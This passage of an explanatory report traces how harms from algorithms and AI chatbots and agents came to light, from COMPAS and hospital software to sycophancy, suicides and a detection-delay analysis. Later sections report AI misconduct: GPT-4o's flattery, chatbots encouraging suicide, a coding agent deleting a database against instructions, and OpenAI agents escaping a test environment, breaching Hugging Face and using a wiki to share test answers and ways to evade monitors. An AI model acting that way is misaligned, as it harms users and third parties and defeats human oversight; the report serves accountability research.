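Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied in July 2016 that this was the wrong comparison. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, and the last row shows that people with a higher-risk rating reoffended at similar rates in both groups. The company said the error rates differed because the groups' overall reoffending rates differed.

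Both sides had described the data correctly. Within months, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no imperfect score can satisfy all such measures of fairness when the groups' underlying rates differ. Chouldechova's proof needs only a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the precision, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Of all the people in the group, a share p(1 − FNR) are rightly rated higher risk and a share (1 − p)FPR are wrongly rated so. By the definition of precision, the second share divided by the first equals (1 − v)/v. Rearranging gives

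FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same v and FNR but different values of p, the right-hand sides differ, so the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a score that never wrongly flags anyone and one that flags no reoffenders.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 400 of the 1,000 in another. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a rate of 26.7%.

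The proof doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. A defendant held in jail because of a false alarm has good reason to prefer equal false positive rates. The base rates also explain only part of the gap in Broward County. If precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the formula implies that Black defendants' false positive rate would have been 1.63 times that of white defendants. It was 1.91 times as high, mainly because the score missed a much larger share of white reoffenders.

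The base rates are uncertain because they count new charges, and police may charge Black people more often for the same conduct. Matias Barenstein also found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. Correcting the error reduced the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. He could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

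Records requests have other limits. ProPublica received the scores but not Northpointe's formula, and data from 2013 and 2014 can't show whether the gap existed in 2008. Agencies may also release only part of what outsiders ask for. Johnson and colleagues report that students at Carnegie Mellon University requested records on Pittsburgh's policing software and learned that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it policed with the tool. That finding concerns the city's decision to use the software and reveals little about the software's errors.

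### Welfare models that cities handed over

Reporters can learn more if they obtain the model itself. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, filed freedom-of-information requests and obtained the model Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. It published the results with Wired in March 2023. With the working model, the reporters could alter one detail of an invented person and see how the person's risk score changed, much as an auditor does with a test account. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score.

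In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of a more careful attempt, a model called Smart Check that Amsterdam had built to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city gave the reporters access to the model and its test results. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender, but an early version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The city's developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and in tests this nearly removed the difference.

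The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November. The city's own staff, not outsiders, had found the problem. But because the reporters had access to both sets of results, they could show that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail it on new ones.

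### Access through a hospital

Some American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such product at a large teaching hospital. They could begin without the manufacturer's permission because the hospital held the scores and the patients' medical and billing records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

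The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

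The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

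An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the bias, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health, which they could measure from the hospital's records. Having those records also allowed them to explain the cause, which outside tests can rarely do.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a mixture of health and cost. This reduced Black patients' excess illness, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%. The press identified the manufacturer as Optum, which replied that its model had predicted cost accurately, as intended, and that doctors should use the score alongside other information. The model did predict cost accurately, but the hospital was using predicted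 cost to decide who needed care.

This route depends on an institution willing to let researchers examine a tool it has bought. Some of the study's researchers had posts at Boston hospitals, which made them closer to insiders than a reporter with a records request. The study appeared in October 2019, nearly four years after the period it covered ended, and does not establish when the bias began.

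### Buying housing adverts on Facebook

Companies that sell a service to the public can't easily keep testers out, because a tester can become a customer. In October 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook advert aimed at people looking for a home, and used Facebook's menus to exclude anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the advert within 15 minutes, although US law forbids housing adverts that discriminate by race. ProPublica published the result on 28 October.

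One purchase showed that Facebook allowed the practice, but not how many landlords used it. Facebook said it had introduced the categories within the previous two years, and in November it promised to block them for housing adverts. A year later, ProPublica bought dozens more adverts that excluded groups including African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps, and Facebook approved them all. The company blamed a technical failure. In March 2019 it settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed to remove targeting by age, gender and postcode from adverts for housing, jobs and credit.

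Even with those options removed, Facebook's software still decided which members of an advertiser's chosen audience saw an advert. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested this step in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying adverts that had the same audience and budget and differed only in content. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include it. They built audiences of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report of where each advert had appeared.

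Facebook delivered adverts for timber jobs to an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs to one that was about 75% Black. Housing adverts also reached different racial mixes depending on their content. To test whether viewers' reactions caused this, the researchers made the pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The adverts still went to different audiences, which suggested that Facebook's automated analysis of the pictures was causing the difference.

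The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination on 28 March 2019, days before the paper appeared. Its complaint covered the delivery of adverts as well as their targeting. The Justice Department sued and settled with the company, by then called Meta, on 21 June 2022. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce differences by race and sex between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who saw it. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the law. The settlement came nearly 68 months after ProPublica's first purchase and a little over three years after the experiment.

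Outside tests can also reveal gaps in official ones. Raji and colleagues note that the US government's regular tests of face recognition did not compare demographic groups until 2019, after an independent audit of commercial products had found large differences by race and gender. The government then found that the technology was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

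### What those affected knew

Robodebt is a clear case of affected people knowing about a harm years before the government accepted the evidence. By late 2016 some recipients had payslips that contradicted their debts. Something similar happened in Arkansas, where software cut disabled people's home care hours. One of them wrote to the state asking it to switch the software off and return to human assessment. Johnson and colleagues found that the state stopped using the software three years later, after losing in court. In Idaho, lawyers who challenged another home care algorithm spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time.

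Defendants in Broward County could dispute their own scores but had no way to see the difference in error rates. In Wisconsin, a court used COMPAS to help sentence Eric Loomis in 2013. He objected that he could not examine its secret formula and that it relied on group data. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in July 2016 but required that judges be warned about the score's limits. His complaint could not have supplied the evidence that ProPublica found in thousands of cases.

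The hospital patients and Facebook users had even less evidence that they had been harmed. A patient whom the software passed over received no rejection letter, and a Black person looking for a flat never saw the advert that excluded her. Complaints work well as a warning when software takes away money or care that people already have, but poorly when it withholds an offer they never knew about.

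Early complaints can also be mistaken. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and other couples reported similar gaps. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who shared their finances could still have different credit histories, and they could not see those differences by comparing their limits. The regulator took 16 months to answer the complaint, but it could demand the bank's records for every applicant in the state.

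## How harms from AI chatbots came to light

Chatbot companies keep records, like the bank behind Apple's credit card, but usually only the user and the company can read a conversation, so outsiders cannot scrape it. The user is best placed to report a harm but may be too ill to recognise it.

Outsiders can question a chatbot themselves, but its answers vary. The software generates each word partly at random, based on everything earlier in the conversation and sometimes on previous conversations. A tester who repeats a harmful exchange word for word may get a harmless reply. The company can also replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in the model's first year.

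Some harm builds up over weeks. Suppose that each reply to a distressed user has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A tester who sends one message will probably see nothing wrong, but a user who receives 200 replies has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of getting at least one harmful reply. Real replies are not independent, because a chatbot that has affirmed a user's delusion tends to keep affirming it. Testers therefore have to simulate whole conversations, which is expensive. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and only after 200 messages, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations, or 600,000 messages, for a 95% chance of seeing one.

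### GPT-4o's flattery

Users can find a fault themselves if it affects enough conversations. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised almost any idea a user proposed, which researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger.

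Complaints reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 25 April, and he replied on X that the company would fix the problem. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o. According to The Decoder (2025), free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the fault.

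OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes what the company had seen before the release and what it thought had gone wrong. During training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

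The new version did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. A/B tests are badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people often like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the positive results. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

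Users were well placed to find the fault because it was common and they all had the same model. If one answer in five is obviously flattering, a user who asks 14 questions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Screenshots are easy to cherry-pick or fake, but for a few days anyone could check one by typing in the same question. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

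It is less clear when the fault began. Altman wrote on 27 April that "the last couple" of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, so some of the problem probably predated the release on 24 April. Outsiders could not measure either version once OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI withdrew the worst version five days after releasing it, but users may have received excessive flattery for longer than that.

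### Suicides and delusions

The earliest known death linked to a chatbot came to light on 28 March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre published an interview with the widow of a man in his thirties. He had spent six weeks talking to "Eliza", a character on an app made by the American company Chai Research. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that his wife found the conversations after his death and that La Libre read them.

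The man was already very anxious about climate change. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity. Belga reports that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him from suicide, and The Markup (2023) reports that it encouraged him. His widow and his psychiatrist both believed he would still be alive without these exchanges, although she had been worried about his mental state before they began.

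The first reports conflicted on which model was involved. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) described the chatbot as using ChatGPT technology, whereas Belga identified it as GPT-J, an open-source model. Chai's founder said that users who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message about prevention services. Vice reporters tried the app that week and still easily obtained dangerous answers about suicide. A single test was enough to show that the safeguards were weak, but only the widow could have revealed what had happened to her husband. It is not publicly known whether Chai had seen similar conversations before.

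The first major lawsuit concerned Character.AI. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. His mother sued in October 2024, and the New York Times reported his death the same month. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had used the service had died earlier, in November 2023, but her family did not sue until September 2025. Such deaths therefore do not necessarily become public in the order they happened.

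Delusions among chatbot users came to light in a similar way. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he had no confirmed cases. In early May 2025 Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners believed that ChatGPT had given them spiritual missions or revealed cosmic secrets. Some of these people had found one another on Reddit. The New York Times published its own investigation in June. Researchers did not publish a detailed analysis of donated chat logs until March 2026, about ten months after the Rolling Stone article.

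The April update probably made some conversations worse, but it cannot explain all these cases. Some of the relationships described in the press had begun to break down months earlier, and Character.AI and Chai did not use GPT-4o. A more general tendency among chatbots to agree with users could have contributed to all the cases.

The first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If so, OpenAI's software had detected warning signs while Adam was alive, even if no employee saw them.

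Relatives do not always think to check a person's chatbot conversations. The parents of a 29-year-old American woman who died in February 2025 took five months to discover that she had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist". Thongbue Wongbandue died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a woman. Reuters reported his death almost five months later, on the day it published Meta's leaked chatbot rules. Such cases become public only if someone suspects a connection, can open the account and is willing to talk about it, and nobody outside the companies knows how many families never look.

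### The first figures on users in crisis

OpenAI responded to the Raine suit within days, acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 2 September it announced a 120-day programme of changes, which included adding protections for teenagers and moving some conversations that showed acute distress to models that applied its rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

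OpenAI published its first estimates of the share of users who showed signs of crisis in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The last column converts these percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder did.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
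| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so adding up the last column would count some cases more than once. For suicide, the share of messages also includes signs that are less explicit than those counted in the share of users.

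These numbers are sensitive to errors by the software that classifies conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose the software flags 80% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. If it flags 0.15% of all users, the true share is only about 0.06%, or 500,000 people instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI may have corrected for such mistakes, but its announcement includes no error rates. The software could also miss people who hide their intentions, which would make the estimates too low.

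The figures count people who showed signs of crisis, not people whom ChatGPT had harmed. To estimate harm, outsiders would also need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI said that an updated model had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use, but did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

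OpenAI separately tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations. The new model met the company's standards in 91% of the conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. These results support the claim of improvement, but they do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The standard itself is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

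OpenAI had long tested new models for how they handled suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only with this announcement. In May it had acknowledged that it was researching emotional reliance but had not made this part of its release process. OpenAI therefore knew about the general risk before the Raine suit, though this does not show that it knew how many users were affected.

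### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

By October 2026 OpenAI faced suits from nine American states. Florida sued in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI rushed models to release with too little testing despite warnings from whistleblowers.

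Individuals and families are suing too, and California's courts have combined many of their cases into one coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October, including one by the family of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide that April. Survivors can also describe what happened to them. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

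Harm can also be spread over many messages. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after a seizure in February 2026. Her parents sued in October, alleging that GPT-4o had drawn up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Single questions about the drug might not have produced such a plan, so a tester would have needed to imitate a patient who was unhappy with her treatment and kept asking.

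Courts have so far mostly decided whether cases can continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the mother's suit against Character.AI. The company had argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech, but the judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to accept this at that stage. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others. The Raine case is still in progress. No court appears to have ruled after a full trial that a chatbot caused a user's suicide.

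OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The company says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the company's usage rules. His parents reply that the chatbot also gave him harmful information and drew him away from people who could have helped. These claims can all be true, so a court would have to decide how much the harmful replies mattered and whether a safer product would have prevented his death.

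ChatGPT use before a suicide is, on its own, weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The person's conversations with ChatGPT are stronger evidence but, like the donated logs, cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

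Only the company could get closer to an answer, by running A/B tests of different versions of the model. The states may have an easier task than the families, because claiming that OpenAI misled customers about safety does not necessarily require proving that it caused a particular death.

### Misuse that companies and victims report

Some users are trying to cause harm and have good reason to hide their conversations. Except in rare public cases such as Grok's images, usually either the company finds the misuse in its own records or a victim discovers the consequences.

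OpenAI published its first major report on covert influence operations in May 2024. It had banned accounts linked to five campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write or translate posts. Outsiders who saw the posts could not see who had asked the models for them, but they can sometimes find such a campaign from how its accounts behave. Later in 2024, researchers at Clemson University found at least 686 accounts on X that were using AI to post political replies. The researchers recognised the use of AI partly from mistakes in the posts, a method that fails against more careful operators.

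AI-assisted hacking leaves evidence on the target's computers, but that evidence seldom shows which model was used. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and banned the accounts. It had the attackers' instructions to Claude, which no target could have seen. Security specialists complained that the public report lacked the technical details they needed to look for the same attackers in their own systems.

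Companies do not always report what they find to the people in danger. Eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided the account did not show a credible or imminent plan. The public learned of this after the attack. Outsiders could not have found the attacker's conversation with ChatGPT beforehand through test accounts, donated logs or requests for public data. OpenAI later changed its rules on when to notify the police.

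Victims may also learn of misuse without the company's help. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports that James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him.

### Agents that affected other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that can write replies and also take actions, such as running programs or using websites. Its mistakes can be obvious to its user. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on X that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database despite instructions not to change anything. He could show his conversation with the agent and the damage it had done, and Replit's chief executive apologised within days. When an agent damages a system that doesn't belong to its user, the victim has evidence of the damage but may not know whose agent caused it.

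Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder who had stolen login credentials and reached some internal datasets. Its security software, which uses AI to sort through alerts, caught the intrusion. In *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent had run the entire attack, but that it did not know which model had powered the agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the attack one of the first documented cases of its kind.

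Investigators at Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. They first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what they said would usually take days. They learned from the log how the agent had broken in, but not who had sent it.

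OpenAI admitted that its own agent had caused the hack. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported on 22 July that the agent had escaped from a restricted environment during one of the company's own security tests. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The public had no access to the model and so could not have tested it, and the victim was the first outsider to detect the harm.

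Outside researchers found the next case. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents when they came across DseWiki, a little-used German programming site that anyone can edit. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits there, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents had used the pages to exchange test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and methods of avoiding human monitors.

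Public evidence pointed to OpenAI. About half the agents chose usernames suggesting a connection to the company. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and recorded later visits by OpenAI employees. Each clue was circumstantial, since anyone can choose a username and many companies use Microsoft's cloud, but together they made a strong case. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

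The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). The researchers published their findings 103 days after that edit. A moderator outside OpenAI had seen the agents' pages much earlier and had begun deleting them in June. But he didn't need to work out who had written the pages to delete them, and the agents responded by creating backups.

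OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks before the report, according to people who spoke to Seetharaman and Satter. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to develop one.

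The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. Officials could have received the report before the researchers published, but the public did not learn about the incident from it.

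Once people knew what to look for, they found more websites where AI agents had left messages. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) described further discoveries on 9 September, and another researcher counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding sites the next day. Volunteers could find the messages because they were on pages that anyone could search, unlike private conversations with ChatGPT.

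OpenAI's records covered cases that the volunteers could not see. By 25 September the company had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases its agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed passwords and keys, and in others they had posted unwanted material that site owners had to clean up. OpenAI published summaries without naming the sites, so outsiders could not tell how many of these cases they had already found.

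## How long detection took across the cases

Outsiders took 103 days to document the OpenAI agents' edits to the German wiki, and most other harms took longer. The table compares 14 harms by detection delay, the time from onset to documented detection. The table gives a range or a minimum where the onset is uncertain.

The harms also differ in who could see them. Anyone could see public harms, but only the people affected and the operator could see private ones. Hidden harms did not show in any one person's experience, so finding them required comparing many people's experiences or checking the operator's records. Two harms were partly public. Anyone could see the likes in Honduras and the scam adverts on Facebook, but not who controlled the fake accounts or how many scams were running.

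| Harm | Method | Visibility | Onset | First signal | Documented detection | Fix | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Search of public pages | Public | 24 May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | By September 2026 | 3 months |
| Grok undressing people on X | Scraping | Public | By 6 May 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 5 January 2026 | January 2026 (partial) | 8 months or more |
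| Fake likes in Honduras | Employee's investigation | Partly public | By June 2018 | July 2019 | July 2019 | July 2019 | 13 months or more |
| Scam adverts on Meta's platforms | Leak | Partly public | By 2022 | By February 2024 | November 2025 | Incomplete | 34 months or more |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users' complaints | Private | By 25 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 7 days or more |
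| Chatbots endorsing delusions | Donated records | Private | By early May 2025 | May 2025 | March 2026 | Partial | 10 months or more |
| Meta chatbots' sexual role play with minors | Reporters' tests | Private | Early 2024 | April 2025 | April 2025 | August 2025–January 2026 | 13–15 months |
| Robodebt | Complaints | Private | July 2015 | Late 2016 | April 2017 | November 2019 | 21 months |
| Housing adverts that excluded racial groups | Test purchases | Hidden | October 2014–October 2016 | October 2016 | October 2016 | March 2019 (agreed) | 0–24 months |
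| Promotion matched to minors' interests on TikTok | Test accounts | Hidden | By December 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 | None known | 6 months or more |
| COMPAS error rates | Public records | Hidden | 2008–2013 | May 2016 | May 2016 | None known | 29–100 months |
| Facebook's ranking change | Leak | Hidden | January 2018 | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2020 (partial) | 44 months |
| Racial bias in hospital software | Access through a hospital | Hidden | By 2015 | October 2019 | October 2019 | Unclear | 46 months or more |
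| Skewed delivery of job and housing adverts | Test purchases | Hidden | Unknown | By March 2019 | April 2019 | June 2022 (agreed) | Unknown |

The table leaves out suicides after chatbot use, YouTube's alleged radicalisation of viewers and Instagram's effect on girls' body image, because the published evidence does not settle whether the system caused the harm.

Thirteen of the harms have a known minimum detection delay. The median of those minimums is 13 months, so the true median delay for these harms is at least that long.

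Several entries depend on which dates are used. The Grok delay falls to a week if the count starts with the surge in late December instead of the first press report. For Robodebt, the Ombudsman published cases of wrong debts after 21 months, but the government took almost 53 months to concede that such debts were unlawful. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI itself published the first detailed account of it.

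### Method and visibility

None of the methods has more than four cases, so the next table lists the delays instead of averaging them.

| Method | Cases | Detection delays |
|---|---|---|
| Searching or scraping public pages | 2 | 3 months; at least 8 months |
| Donated records | 1 | At least 10 months |
| Test accounts, test conversations and test purchases | 4 | 0–24 months; at least 6 months; 13–15 months; unknown |
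| Complaints | 2 | At least 7 days; 21 months |
| Leaks and employees' investigations | 3 | At least 13, at least 34 and 44 months |
| Public records or an institution's cooperation | 2 | 29–100 months; at least 46 months |

Outsiders choose a method to suit the harm, so comparing detection times across methods also means comparing different kinds of harm. Searching public pages looks faster than using leaks or official records, but outsiders search public pages when the harm is already visible and no leak is needed, and they cannot use scraping to find harms in private conversations.

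Comparing detection times is fairer when the harms were equally visible. The COMPAS error rates, the hospital software's bias and the effects of Facebook's ranking change were all hidden, and outsiders learned of them through a records request, a cooperative hospital and a leak, respectively. Each took years to detect. Three of the private harms arose in conversations with chatbots. Reporters who tested Meta's chatbots took 13 to 15 months, and researchers who collected donated logs of delusional conversations took at least 10, so the two delays may be similar despite the different methods. The exception was GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI documented about a week after releasing the update.

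Visibility does not fully explain how long detection took. The people affected by ChatGPT's flattery and by Robodebt could see what was happening to them, and complaints exposed both, but Robodebt took 21 months to detect. One reason is that Centrelink began sending automated letters in bulk only in September 2016, seven months before the Ombudsman's report. Another is that people needed old payslips to disprove a debt, whereas any ChatGPT user could check for flattery.

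Publicly visible harms can also go unmeasured for a long time. Grok's images were public for eight months before anyone counted them, and researchers did so only after the number of images had risen sharply. The fake likes in Honduras were visible for at least 13 months before Facebook announced their removal.

In the table, detection time seems to depend more on how visible a harm is, and how easily one person can recognise it, than on the detection method. Fourteen well-documented cases cannot prove this. Most of the hidden harms are also older than the public ones, so part of the difference in detection time could be due to when they happened.

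### Harms missing from the table

The table includes only detected harms, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 harms begin in the same month and outsiders detect 20 of them within five years, with a median delay of 13 months. The median delay for all 100 is more than five years, but a table of the detected cases would show a median of 13 months.

Hidden harms are the most likely to be missing from the table, so the true gap in detection time between hidden and public harms is probably wider than the table shows. Income apportionment, the less noticeable error in Australian benefits, lasted at least 17 years.

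A second bias affects recent harms. Suppose that four harms begin every January and that outsiders detect them after 6, 18, 36 and 60 months. Detection never gets faster or slower. In December 2026, the record would nevertheless look like this:

| Harms that began in January | Detected so far | Average delay of those detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 of 4 | 30 months |
| 2023 | 3 of 4 | 20 months |
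| 2025 | 2 of 4 | 12 months |
| 2026 | 1 of 4 | 6 months |

The slow discoveries of recent harms have not happened yet, and this alone makes detection appear to have become five times as fast. Statisticians call this right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) review ways to correct for it in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. Not knowing exactly when a harm began is a separate problem, which *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* classes as censoring.

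Early research on COVID-19 shows how much truncation can lower an average. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the time from infection to symptoms using 65 cases from Wuhan known by 20 January 2020. The average was 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after. A larger set of 162 cases, running to 9 February, gave a corrected average of 4.84 days, so the first correction was about right.

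*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that the bias is worse while an outbreak is growing exponentially, because a larger share of cases is recent. The same would apply to AI harms if their number is rising quickly.

Statistical correction has limits. Seaman and colleagues discuss situations, particularly early in an epidemic, in which the data are not enough to determine the true distribution of delays. In the example above, someone who looked only at harms from 2025 and 2026 could not know that a quarter of them take five years to detect.

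The five most recent harms in the main table, which involve the German wiki, Grok, GPT-4o's flattery, delusions and TikTok, have minimum delays of between seven days and ten months. These short delays are weak evidence that outsiders have become faster, because recent harms that take years to detect would not be in the table yet. A harm that began in May 2025 could have a recorded delay of at most 19 months by December 2026, whereas the hospital study appeared at least 46 months after the bias began.

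### Audit surveys and incident databases

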